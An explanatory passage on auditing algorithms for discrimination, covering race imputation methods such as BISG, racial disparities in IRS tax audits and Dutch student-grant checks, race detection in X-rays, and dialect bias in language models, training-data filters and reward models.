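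Gillis distinguishes biased lending inputs that measure a person inaccurately from those that accurately record the effects of unfairness, such as a woman's lower income after discrimination at work. If her lower income makes repayment harder, the theorem gives no reason to remove income, and the input accountability test would allow its use to the extent that ability to repay explains it. Whether the lender should charge her more depends on who ought to bear the cost of that discrimination, which neither the theorem nor the test can determine.

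## Measuring disparities when group membership is not recorded

Almost all the tests described so far require the auditor to know each person's group, and many organisations don't have that information. US companies that issue credit cards or car loans have to show that they don't discriminate by race, but they can't require applicants to state their race. The US tax authority doesn't collect it either. Auditors without this data usually estimate each person's group from other details, although some have found another organisation that already holds it.

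### Estimating race from a name and an address

The standard method in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts from a group's share of the population and uses Bayes' rule to adjust for a person's surname and neighbourhood. With only two categories, Black and not Black, the formula is:

odds of being Black = population odds × surname ratio × neighbourhood ratio

Both ratios are Bayes factors calculated from census tables. They measure how many times more likely a Black person is than a person who is not Black to have that surname or live in that area.

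Take a woman in a part of Autauga County, Alabama, where 10% of adults were Black in the 2010 census. Suppose that Black people make up 12% of the national population and 50% of people with her surname.

1. The population odds are 12/88 = 0.136.
2. The odds among people with her surname are 50/50 = 1, so the surname ratio is 1 / 0.136 = 7.33.
3. The odds in her neighbourhood are 10/90 = 0.111, so the neighbourhood ratio is 0.111 / 0.136 = 0.81.
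4. Her odds are 0.136 × 7.33 × 0.81 = 0.81, which is a probability of 0.81 / 1.81 = 45%.

If she lived in a neighbourhood that was 60% Black, the same surname would give a 92% probability that she is Black. A variant called BIFSG also uses first names. If her first name were three times as common among Black people as among others, the 45% estimate would rise to 71%.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that, among people of the same race, name and neighbourhood are unrelated. This is unlikely to be exactly true, since relatives often share a surname and live near each other.

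US regulators used BISG in a case that led to a $98 million fine against a car-loan company. The case was controversial, partly because researchers found that the method tended to exaggerate disparities. An audit that uses BISG also relies on proxies itself, since name and address stand in for race just as a postcode might in the lender's model.

### How imputation distorts a disparity

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains why the exaggeration happens. An auditor can assign each person to a group if their imputed probability of belonging to it exceeds a cut-off, such as 50% or 80%, and leave out anyone with no probability above the cut-off. Alternatively, the auditor can weight each person by these probabilities, so that the woman in Alabama counts as 0.45 of a Black person and 0.55 of a person who isn't Black.

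Suppose a bank serves two neighbourhoods of 100 people each. The richer one has 70 members of group A and 30 of group B, and the poorer one has 30 of A and 70 of B. The auditor knows only where people live. The first two lending policies below come from Chen and colleagues, and the third reverses the second. The gap is A's approval rate minus B's, in percentage points.

| Approvals in the richer area | Approvals in the poorer area | True gap | Gap with a 50% cut-off | Gap with weighting |
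|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Nobody | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| 70% of A, 80% of B | 20% of A, 30% of B | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| 80% of A, 70% of B | 30% of A, 20% of B | 30 | 54 | 22 |

The cut-off exaggerates the gap under all three policies, because it counts everyone in the richer area as a member of A, including the members of B who got loans there. Weighting gives the right answer only under the first policy, where neighbours get the same decision whatever their group. Its error in a group's approval rate is:

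estimated rate − true rate = −E[Cov(membership, approval | name and address)] / group's share of the population

Under the third policy, the covariance for A is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.021 in both areas. Dividing by A's share of one half gives an error of −4.2 points in A's rate, and B's rate is too high by the same amount. This kind of error is worrying because the bank is treating A better than B within the same neighbourhood, and weighting hides part of the difference the auditor wants to find.

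Chen and colleagues also tested both approaches on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, in which applicants had reported their race. They imputed race from location alone because the public data contain no names. The cut-off overstated the gap in approvals between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while weighting understated it.

Raising the cut-off from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants left out from 6.5% to 63% and tended to increase the error. A high cut-off keeps only the Black and Hispanic applicants who live where their own group is heavily concentrated, and lenders approved them less often than those in more mixed areas. A low cut-off isn't reliable either. It did better here only because two opposite errors partly cancelled out.

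Weighting works well for an algorithm if the imputation includes all the algorithm's inputs, because people with identical inputs get identical decisions. But data connecting those inputs to race are hard to find. Census tables link race to names and neighbourhoods, but not to credit histories.

Imputation can also hide a proxy feature. Sharma demonstrates this for the distributional proxy test, which looks for values of a feature where a group is concentrated. Suppose a group is half the population, and the imputed probability averages 0.9 for members and 0.1 for everyone else. If members make up 95% of the people with some value of the feature, their share will appear to be:

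0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86

With a threshold of 95%, the test would miss this feature. Sharma suggests using the same calculation to lower the threshold to 86%. This calculation requires a sample of people whose group is known. The correction assumes that imputation errors are unrelated to the feature, so it fails for a postcode if the imputation used addresses. The average imputed probability in a postcode may then be close to the group's true share, and the lower threshold would flag too many postcodes.

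### Reporting a range of disparities

Kallus, Mao and Zhou, in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019), report every disparity that the data allow instead of a single estimate. The auditor has one dataset with decisions and addresses and another with race and addresses, but can't match individuals between them. Among people with the same address details, the Fréchet–Hoeffding inequalities limit how many can be both members of a group and approved:

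max(0, P(member) + P(approved) − 1) ≤ P(member and approved) ≤ min(P(member), P(approved))

Under the second lending policy, the bank approves 73 of the 100 people in the richer area, where 70 people belong to A. Between 43 and 70 of those approved must therefore belong to A. In the poorer area it approves 27 people, and any number of them could belong to A. A's overall approval rate is therefore between 43% and 97%. The bank approves 100 people in total, so B's rate is 57% if A's is 43%, and 3% if A's is 97%. The gap is between −14 and 94 points, so the auditor can't tell which group does better. Under the first policy the gap is exactly 40 points, because the bank treats everyone in an area alike.

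The same approach gives ranges for differences in true positive rates. A wide range shows how much of a precise estimate would come from assumptions, so it isn't a fault in the method. But it may be no use to a regulator who has to decide whether to act.

### Racial disparities in US tax audits

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) studied how the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) chooses whom to audit. They had about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and records of 780,000 audits, but no data on race. They therefore used BIFSG to estimate each taxpayer's probability of being Black from first name, surname and census block group, an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 people. The method of Kallus, Mao and Zhou gave ranges too wide to show whether the IRS audited Black taxpayers more or less often than others.

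To narrow the range, the researchers combined two estimates with opposite errors. The first was the weighted gap. The second was the slope of a regression that predicts whether the IRS audited someone from p, the imputed probability that the person is Black:

weighted gap = true gap − E[Cov(audited, Black | p)] / Var(Black)

regression gap = true gap + E[Cov(audited, p | Black)] / Var(p)

The weighted gap is too small if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than other taxpayers with the same p. The regression gap is too large if, among people of the same race, those with a higher p face more audits, perhaps because they have lower incomes. If both conditions hold, the true gap lies between the two estimates.

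Suppose a tax office serves two neighbourhoods of 1,000 taxpayers each. In the first, 20% are Black, and the office audits 2% of Black taxpayers and 1% of the others. In the second, 80% are Black, and the rates are 2.5% and 1.5%. Across both neighbourhoods, the office audits 2.4% of Black taxpayers and 1.1% of the others, so the true gap is 1.3 points. The office audits 1.2% of everyone in the first neighbourhood and 2.3% in the second, so the weighted gap is 2.08% − 1.42% = 0.66 points. The regression gap is (2.3 − 1.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 1.83 points.

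Treasury economists checked both conditions by matching about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina's voter register, which records voters' self-reported race. Both conditions held there, and voter records from six other states gave similar results. The imputed probabilities were reasonably accurate, although they may have been too low for Black people with low incomes who claimed a particular tax credit.

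Elzayn and colleagues estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at a rate 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points higher than that of other taxpayers, or 2.9 to 4.7 times as high. The gap is large, since the IRS audited only about 0.5% of all taxpayers. The researchers kept the 2.9 to 4.7 range in the version published in 2025. They found similar results for other years between 2010 and 2018, and when they imputed race from location alone.

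Much of the gap involved the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supports working people on low and middle incomes. The IRS audited 1.45% of people who claimed it and 0.31% of everyone else, and Black taxpayers were more likely to claim it. But this explained only part of the gap, because among people who claimed the credit, the IRS still audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others.

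The estimates are less reliable for people who didn't claim the credit. The researchers couldn't confirm the second condition for this group, and in North Carolina the true gap slightly exceeded the estimated upper limit.

### How the choice of target produced the gap

Race couldn't have entered the selection directly, because the IRS doesn't record it and software selects most of the credit claimants who are audited. One possible explanation was that Black claimants underpaid more tax. Ordinary audits couldn't test this because of selective labels, but the IRS also audits a random sample of taxpayers, checking their returns almost line by line. The researchers used nearly 72,000 of these random audits from 2010 to 2014 and found that, among claimants who underpaid by similar amounts, the IRS audited Black claimants more often.

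They then used the random audits to simulate other ways of selecting the same share of claimants. Two simulations ranked people by the total tax they had underpaid, and two ranked them by how much they had overclaimed in refundable credits, which the government pays out even to people who owe no tax. In each pair, one ranking used the true amounts and the other used a model's predictions. The IRS couldn't use the true amounts in practice, but including them separates the effect of the target from the effect of prediction errors. The rates below are weighted estimates.

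| How claimants are selected | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| True overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| True total underpayment | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Predicted total underpayment | 0.45% | 1.71% |

Changing the target from overclaimed credits to underpaid tax reversed the gap. The largest underpayments came mostly from people who hid so much business income that they appeared poor enough to claim the credit, and these people were disproportionately not Black. Overclaimed credits more often came from mistakes about which children a person could claim. Auditors found such mistakes on an estimated 27% to 31% of Black claimants' returns and 15% to 16% of other claimants' returns. The researchers suggest that family structure contributes to this difference, because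 the rules often prevent someone from claiming an unmarried partner's child.

The IRS keeps the details of how it chooses whom to audit confidential, but government documents describe its main programme for these audits as a search for people who don't qualify for credits. The simulated model with that goal also nearly reproduced the actual gap. Like the health-care algorithm that predicted costs, the IRS's system seems to have had a narrower target than many people would choose. Whether that target was wrong is a question of policy, not of errors in the records. Congress doesn't require the IRS to prioritise overclaimed credits over other unpaid tax.

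The target explains only part of the actual gap of 1.96 points, since selecting people by their true overclaimed credits would produce a gap of 1.08 points. Prediction errors probably account for some of the rest. For example, the IRS uses birth records to check who can claim a child, and information about the father was missing much more often for children claimed by Black taxpayers.

Pursuing total underpayment would also make audits more expensive. Auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. The researchers estimate that the extra tax found would far exceed the extra cost, but the IRS might have to audit fewer people in the short term.

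### The Dutch student-grant checks

The Dutch education agency DUO pays a larger grant to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023 it used a simple points system to decide whose address to check. Students got more points if they were in vocational education, were young or lived near their parents. Staff then worked through the list of students and chose whom to investigate, usually with a home visit.

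In 2023, journalists reported that more than 95% of students who appealed against DUO's decisions had a migration background. DUO doesn't record students' origins, so it couldn't say whether its checks were biased. The consultancy PwC studied migration figures by postcode but couldn't be certain that DUO had treated similar students alike.

Exact figures came from the national statistics office. Algorithm Audit's *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education* describes how DUO sent the office students' citizen numbers, risk categories and any check results. The office matched these to its data on where students and their parents were born. It returned only totals for groups of students, rounded to the nearest ten, and withheld results for groups of fewer than ten people. Neither DUO nor Algorithm Audit, the foundation that analysed the data,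 learned any individual student's origin.

Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) reports the results for 248,650 students who received the grant in 2014. It compares students with a non-European migration background (born outside Europe, or with a parent who was) with students of Dutch origin:

| Stage | How many times as likely, compared with students of Dutch origin |
|---|---|
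| A high-risk rating from the points system | 2.0 |
| Selection for a check by staff | 6.2 |
| A home visit that found no misuse | 3.0 |

Education and distance drove the disparity in the points system. Students with a non-European background made up 63% of those at the lowest levels of vocational education, but 13% of university students. They made up more than 40% of students living within a kilometre of their parents but at a different postcode, and 11% of those living more than 50 kilometres away. Age partly offset the disparity, because these students tended to be older and the system gave more points to younger students.

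Most of the disparity arose after the points system had rated students' risk. Students with a non-European background made up 22% of grant recipients, 36% of those rated high risk and 63% of those whom staff selected. Among students rated low risk, staff were still 1.8 times as likely to select someone with a non-European background. An auditor who examined only the algorithm would have missed this. Staff prejudice may have been the cause, but so may the instructions staff followed, such as a rule that exempted student houses from visits. The totals didn't break down staff selections by distance or type of education, so they can't be used to measure how much of the disparity those characteristics explained.

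In 2019, the average for students with a non-European background hid a disparity within the group. The Dutch-born children of non-European migrants were still over-represented among students rated high risk, even though students with a non-European background were overall 0.9 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get that rating. Many in the group were recent migrants whose parents' address was unknown, and the system put them in a separate "unknown" category. Staff were also 3.6 times as likely to select students with a non-European background for a check.

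DUO found more misuse among students with a non-European background, but it had also checked them more. It investigated too few students at random to compare the groups. The findings of misuse are also doubtful. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024), DUO could withdraw a grant after a few conversations with neighbours, and it lost a quarter of the court cases that students brought. A model trained on these findings would have learned from biased labels as well as a biased selection. The government apologised in 2024 and later announced €61 million in compensation.

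### Searching for unequal treatment without group data

The DUO figures also gave researchers a chance to test a method that doesn't use group membership at all. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, divided the students into clusters with similar characteristics and looked for clusters with unusually many high-risk ratings:

1. Put all the students in one cluster.
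2. Find the cluster whose ratings vary most and split it in two by education, age and distance from parents.
3. Repeat until another split would make a cluster too small.
4. Test the differences between clusters on a fifth of the data held back from the first three steps, with a stricter standard of significance to allow for repeated testing.

The method produced three clusters from the 2014 data. The researchers then used the statistics office's totals to estimate how many students in each cluster had a non-European background.

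| Main characteristics of the cluster | Share of students | Rated high risk | Non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocational students, often living near their parents | 16% | 50% | 41% |
| Students in higher professional education | 57% | 19% | 17% |
| University students | 26% | 3% | 10% |

This is a fairly easy test for the method because the points system used the same three characteristics as the clustering, so the clusters mostly reproduced its rules. Only the statistics office's data showed that the rules affected students with a non-European background more. An auditor with no group data could still use the clusters to decide which groups to investigate. But the researchers analysed only the risk ratings, so they didn't test the method on staff's selection of students, where the disparity was larger.

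### Other ways to get group data

Asking people directly is simpler. US lenders may invite applicants to state their race if they explain that answering is voluntary and won't affect the decision. The main problem is that people who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose a lender approves half of group A and half of group B, and members of A are equally likely to answer whether approved or rejected. In B, 60% of approved applicants answer but only 30% of rejected ones do. Of 1,000 applicants from B, 300 approved and 150 rejected applicants will answer, so B's approval rate will appear to be 67% instead of 50%. Asking before the decision reduces this risk, though people who expect to be rejected may still be less willing to answer.

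Group membership reported by only some people can still improve an audit that relies on imputation. Elzayn and colleagues used North Carolina's voter register, which covered a small fraction of US taxpayers, to check the imputed probabilities and the direction of the errors. A lender could do the same with the applicants who report their group membership, if it accounts for how they differ from those who don't.

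Linking records through a third party, as DUO did, avoids the problem of missing answers if the third party has nearly complete data. It also keeps sensitive information away from the organisation under investigation. But the auditor has to use the third party's categories. In the Dutch figures, students count as Dutch if they and both their parents were born in the Netherlands, so the figures can't show whether DUO's checks affected the grandchildren of migrants. Matching can also be incomplete when there is no shared identity number. The Treasury economists matched people by name and address and found a unique match for only 47%.

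Encrypted computation could let an auditor count people by group without anyone seeing an individual's answer. In a simple version, members of group B have the value 1 and everyone else has 0. A member of B picks a random number, say 37, gives it to the lender and gives 64 to an independent auditor. The two numbers add up to 101, which becomes 1 because everyone agrees to ignore the hundreds. Neither the lender nor the auditor can tell from one number alone whether the person belongs to B. They each add up their numbers for all the approved applicants, then combine the two totals to find how many belong to B. Real systems use much larger numbers so that they can count more people.

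In 2018, Chen and colleagues wrote that regulators relied on imputation because they had no secure protocols of this kind for measuring disparities. Encryption can't make up for missing or false answers, since people still have to state their group. A total that covers only one person can reveal that person's answer, so an encrypted audit needs a minimum group size, like the statistics office's limit of ten.

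## Proxies hidden in images, text and language-model training

A proxy such as a postcode has its own column in a dataset, so an auditor can test or delete it. In images and text, a proxy can be spread across the whole input. No single pixel of an X-ray means anything by itself, and a dialect consists of many small choices of grammar, spelling and vocabulary throughout a passage. An auditor can still train a classifier to predict the protected attribute from the whole image or passage, as with a table of features. It is much harder to find out which parts of the input carry the information, or whether a model trained for another purpose uses it.

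### Race in X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans, which radiologists widely believe they can't do themselves. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. The chest X-ray networks also worked well on datasets they weren't trained on.

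To check whether obvious differences between patients could explain these results, the researchers predicted race from other information, without the images:

| Information | AUC for predicting race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses | Up to 0.61 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and build together | Up to 0.65 |

None of these predicted race nearly as well as the images did, and the researchers couldn't identify what the networks were using instead. The AUC stayed above 0.95 when the researchers shrank chest X-rays to 160 by 160 pixels. The networks could still predict race after a filter had removed all recognisable anatomy. In an earlier version of the study, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), the team divided each X-ray into nine squares. Blanking out any one square left the AUC at 0.90 or 0.91, and eight of the nine squares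 gave an AUC of at least 0.75 on their own. A developer therefore can't remove information about race just by cropping the X-ray.

Other kinds of scan may reveal less about race. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks could accurately predict age and sex, but not race, from heart ultrasound videos. The race predictions also worked poorly at other hospitals and seemed to depend on known differences between the patient groups.

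Unlike diagnostic models, these networks had been trained to predict race. To test whether a diagnostic model also picks up race, Banerjee and colleagues used a probe, a small classifier trained on another model's internal values. They trained a network to detect disease, froze it, replaced its last layer, and trained only the new layer to predict race. The AUC was 0.86 for identifying Black patients, 0.84 for White patients and 0.80 for Asian patients.

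A probe measures how well race can be predicted from the model's internal representations, but the part of the network that made the diagnosis may not have used that information.

### Shortcut testing

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, developed a method that goes further. They count the influence of an attribute as a shortcut if it makes a model less fair without improving its performance much. This definition allows for attributes such as age, which have a real connection with many diseases. The test has five steps:

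1. Build a network whose main layers feed two outputs, one for the diagnosis and one for the patient's age.
2. Choose a number, λ, that controls how much the age output affects the training of the shared layers.
3. Train the network, then use a probe to measure how well its internal values predict age.
4. Measure how much the true and false positive rates for the diagnosis vary with age.
5. Repeat with many values of λ, and check whether the networks that encode age more strongly are also less fair.

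Each training step changes the shared layers like this:

change = step that improves the diagnosis + λ × step that improves the age prediction

A positive λ makes the network encode age more strongly, and a negative λ pushes it to discard information about age. Setting λ to zero gives an ordinary diagnostic model.

The researchers trained 125 networks to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. They then repeated the experiment with two altered versions of the training data. In one, they increased the age difference between patients with and without the condition to about 11 years. In the other, they removed the difference.

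| Training data | Correlation between age encoding and unfairness | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.22 | Yes |
| Exaggerated age difference | 0.67 | Yes |
| No age difference | −0.12 | No |

The results also show why a probe isn't enough. Brown and colleagues compared networks whose probes predicted age about equally well, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance varied by 1.6% per decade of age in the networks trained on balanced data and by 47% per decade in those trained on the exaggerated data. An auditor who used only the probe would have judged the two sets of networks equally risky.

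For race, the researchers tested networks that detect an enlarged heart. Networks that encoded race more strongly tended to be less fair (correlation 0.47). Some of the 125 networks were fairer than the ordinary model and just as accurate, so the developer could have chosen one of them instead.

A model for skin conditions gave a different result. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the other patients, the model encoded age strongly, and its performance on acne varied by up to 53% per decade. But changing how strongly it encoded age had no significant effect on fairness (p = 0.07). Brown and colleagues concluded that a shortcut wasn't the cause, so removing information about age would probably not have solved the problem. However, this p-value is only weak evidence that there was no effect.

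Unlike the tests of proxy use in tabular models, shortcut testing doesn't require the auditor to identify the part of the model that encodes the attribute. But it requires retraining the model many times, which an outsider with access only to the trained model can't do. It also measures fairness against recorded diagnoses, which may be biased.

### Dialect and toxicity labels

African American English (some researchers call it African American Language) is a variety of English with its own consistent grammar. In "he be driving", for example, "be" marks a habitual action. Many but not all Black Americans speak it, so it can indicate a writer's race without any mention of race.

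Classifiers that detect toxic posts learn from posts that people have labelled as offensive or harmless. The target outcome is whether a post is abusive, but the proxy label is an annotator's reaction to it. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) summarises 2019 research by Sap and colleagues, which found that tweets in African American English were more likely to be labelled offensive. The paper adds that people who don't speak the dialect often perceive it as obscene.

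As with other biased labels, a classifier that learns this prejudice will look more accurate when a developer tests it against labels from the same annotators.

### The same message in two dialects

Sociolinguists study prejudice about accents with the matched guise test, in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, adapted it for language models. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard English. They put each version into a prompt such as "A person who says … tends to be", then measured how likely the model was to continue with words such as "lazy" or "intelligent":

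association = average of ln[P(word | African American English) / P(word | standard English)]

If "lazy" has a probability of 2% after one tweet and 1% after its translation, that pair contributes ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The prompt never mentions race, and the two versions mean the same thing, so a consistent difference must come from how they are written.

The researchers tested 12 models, the newest of which was GPT-4. When they asked GPT-4 about African Americans directly, the words it associated most strongly with them included "passionate" and "intelligent". For the dialect, the strongest associations were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Training with human feedback made the answers to direct questions more positive but had no clear effect on the associations with the dialect.

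Hofmann and colleagues also gave the models hypothetical decisions to make. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they convicted in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in African American English, compared with 62.1% when it was in standard English. For murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. No real court or employer would decide like this, so the figures show the direction of the bias but not how much it would affect real decisions.

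Newer models have similar biases. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used the same tweets to test Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. The researchers measured the gap between dialects with this formula:

d = average difference in scores / standard deviation of the differences

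By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. When the models rated the tweets separately, all three scored the standard English versions as more articulate, with d between about 0.6 and 0.7. When they rated both versions side by side, the gap widened for most traits, and DeepSeek-V3's average d rose by 52%. Employers compare applicants when they draw up a shortlist, so a test that presents one text at a time could underestimate the bias. But side-by-side comparison did not have a consistent effect in other versions of Llama.

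Equal ratings can also hide a difference. A model might rate both versions a 3 for intelligence but be more likely to give a 1 or a 2 to the tweet in African American English than to the other version. Kondapally and colleagues found this pattern for several positive traits in Llama-3.1-8B, so auditors should examine the probabilities where they can.

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two other models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, to complete 2,219 sentences on gender, race, religion and politics. In some prompts the user wrote in standard English and said he was Black, and in others he gave the instruction in African American English. Stating that the user was Black increased refusals. Using the dialect reduced refusals to almost zero, and the answers were closer to the original Wikipedia text but more negative.

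These results don't isolate the effect of dialect. The version in African American English began with "Yo" and asked for a "quick lil'" answer, while the plain standard English version was formal, so the models may have been responding to the casual tone. All five models in these two studies are smaller or older than the leading models of late 2026, which may behave differently.

*Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) audits 12 "System One" decision models, which score a fixed set of options instead of writing text. The first such model, Jev, appeared in September 2026, and companies already use it to score job candidates and screen new clients. The audit used three sets of standard test questions about social bias, including one on social class. These general questions can't show how a model will treat a particular employer's applicants. An employer or lender could test that by submitting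 pairs of applications with the same qualifications or finances but different names or dialects.

### Filters that stand in for quality

Training a language model begins with billions of web pages. Developers want the ones that will improve the model, but they can't read them all, so they use a small classifier to score each page for quality.

The filter for the popular dataset FineWeb-Edu shows how far such a score can be from the original goal. To find educational pages, its developers had a large language model rate a sample of pages from 0 to 5, then trained a much smaller model to predict those ratings. Pages with a predicted rating of at least 3 are typically kept. The small model's prediction is a proxy for the large model's rating, which is a proxy for educational value, which is itself a proxy for usefulness in training. Bias can enter at each of these steps.

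Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested this filter and two similar ones with controlled rewriting, which changes only one attribute of a text. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49 with the FineWeb-Edu filter, and by slightly more with the others. Depending on the filter, the rewriting moved between 5% and just over 7% of documents from rejected to accepted.

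They also asked people to rate 100 of the documents using the same instructions as the large language model. The human ratings were 0.77 points lower on average, which suggests that part of the problem was already in the labels used to train the small classifier. But the researchers had picked documents whose scores changed a lot after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary web pages. Rewriting may also have made some documents clearer, in which case part of the increase was deserved.

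Filtering text for one style can exclude people who write in another. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) studied an earlier filter and argued that every method of selecting text involves a judgement about whose language is good. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) looked for African American English in 12 collections of training text. A dialect classifier flagged 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in most collections, and only 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu.

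Some of the loss came from a simple list of banned words. Deas and colleagues' figures for the C4 dataset imply that the list removed about 8% of all documents, but 37% of those flagged as African American English. They also ran 16 automated filters on 235,490 flagged documents and an equal number in standard English, and 13 of the filters were more likely to remove the flagged documents.

The classifier's errors weaken this comparison. When Deas and colleagues showed flagged documents from C4 to native speakers of the dialect, the speakers often found no features of it. The classifier did worst where it was most confident. The filter test used documents that the classifier gave a probability of at least 80%, and the native speakers confirmed fewer than a third of such documents in C4. Many of the others were lists of search terms and musicians' names, so the filters may often have been removing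 junk.

The flagged documents were also shorter, averaging 510 words or tokens compared with 785. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that quality classifiers can respond to length even when it is unrelated to quality. A fairer test would compare matched texts of the same length, as the tests of dialect bias do.

Filters meant to remove harmful text can have similar side effects. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) counted how often such filters removed mentions of different groups of people and found that both word lists and classifiers removed mentions of women the most.

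### Preference ratings as labels

After learning from web text, most language models go through a second stage of training that rewards good answers. Developers show raters two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then train a reward model to predict the raters' choices, and use its scores to train the language model. The target outcome is a good answer, and the proxy label is the answer a rater picked.

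Bias can enter because raters' reactions to a dialect affect their choices, or because raters rarely see answers written in it. Mire and colleagues note that developers publish little about who the raters are. Some labels don't come from people. RewardBench, a widely used benchmark for reward models, includes pairs in which a stronger language model's answer automatically counts as better than a weaker model's.

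Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts from this benchmark, each with a better and a worse answer. They translated the prompts and answers into African American English using software with rules for grammar and for spelling that reflects pronunciation. All 17 models became less accurate at picking the better answer, by an average of four percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. When a prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model correctly scored a refusal higher in standard English, but after translation it scored an answer that revealed the PIN higher.

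The researchers also compared scores for the same text in both dialects. When the software did the translation, every reward model scored standard English higher, with effect sizes (d) between 0.44 and 1.03. On 2,365 pairs of texts written or translated by people, six models scored standard English significantly higher, nine scored African American English higher, and two showed no significant difference.

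Mire and colleagues partly attribute the disagreement to the human texts, which were mostly tweets without a prompt, unlike a reward model's usual input. The translations could also have contributed. One turned "upload" into "uploat", and a model that penalises misspellings would appear biased against the dialect. The finding that reward models score standard English higher in general is therefore less certain.

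When the prompt was in African American English, the reward models also gave higher scores to replies in standard English. This may not be a mistake. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used their dialect as less desirable than one that used standard English. The right label depends on what these users want, which may vary between people and situations.

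Another approach is to check whose opinions a reward model scores highly. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) did this for seven open reward models, using data that included survey answers from 60 demographic groups.

Image generators use reward models too. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026) describes an audit in which Abdel Magid and colleagues adjusted images to raise their scores from several reward models. Adjusting for one model's score increased the rate of sexualised images by 19% for female subjects and 7% for male subjects. With two other models, more than 80% of Black subjects were classified as White after the adjustment.

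### Edits that change too much

Controlled rewriting works only if the rewrite changes nothing except the attribute under test. Language models often correct spelling or alter the length and tone of a text at the same time. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting twice. For a text that lacks the attribute, the two estimates of its effect on the reward are:

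one rewrite: reward(rewrite) − reward(original)

two rewrites: reward(rewrite) − reward(rewrite changed back)

Suppose a negative film review full of typos gets a reward of 2. A language model makes the review positive but also corrects the typos, and the reward rises to 5. The language model then makes the review negative again without putting the typos back, and the reward falls to 4. Comparing the first rewrite with the original gives 5 − 2 = 3 as the effect of a positive tone, but 2 of those points come from the corrected typos. Comparing the two rewrites, which are both free of typos, gives an effect of 5 − 4 = 1.

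Averaging the second estimate over many texts gives the right answer if side effects are equally likely in both directions and their effect on the reward doesn't depend on the attribute. The first assumption would probably fail for Mire and colleagues' translations. Translating into African American English can introduce misspellings such as "uploat", while translating back into standard English would tend to remove them, so the errors wouldn't cancel out.

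Edited images have the same problem. The matched images in *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) were supposed to differ only in a person's apparent race or gender, but often also differed in details such as earrings, facial hair or the background.

Xu tried to avoid this by changing only the lightness of the skin in a single image. One of the models Xu tested was LAION-Aesthetics, which developers use to filter training images. Making the skin darker raised the model's scores on 54 computer-generated images, but lowered them on photographs of 210 real people, by less than a sixth as much. An auditor who used only generated faces, which are easier to produce in matched sets, would have been wrong about the direction of the effect on real photographs.

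On the real photographs, LAION-Aesthetics gave its highest scores to images close to the original and lower scores when Xu made the skin either lighter or darker. To check whether skin was the cause, Xu changed the lightness of everything except the skin by the same amount. The scores fell by a similar amount, so the drop was mostly due to the editing itself. A control edit like this adds little work to any rewriting test. Xu also tried to change people's body shape but concluded that the method couldn't test it, because stretching the image always left visible distortions. Since race involves much more than skin tone, these results don't contradict the findings of Abdel Magid and colleagues.

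### Tracing bias back to the training data

Probes and controlled rewriting can show that a model has a bias, but not which training examples caused it. Influence functions try to identify those examples directly, but they struggled even with an X-ray network of 11 million parameters. The quality classifiers that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested are built on a model with 110 million parameters, and large language models have billions.

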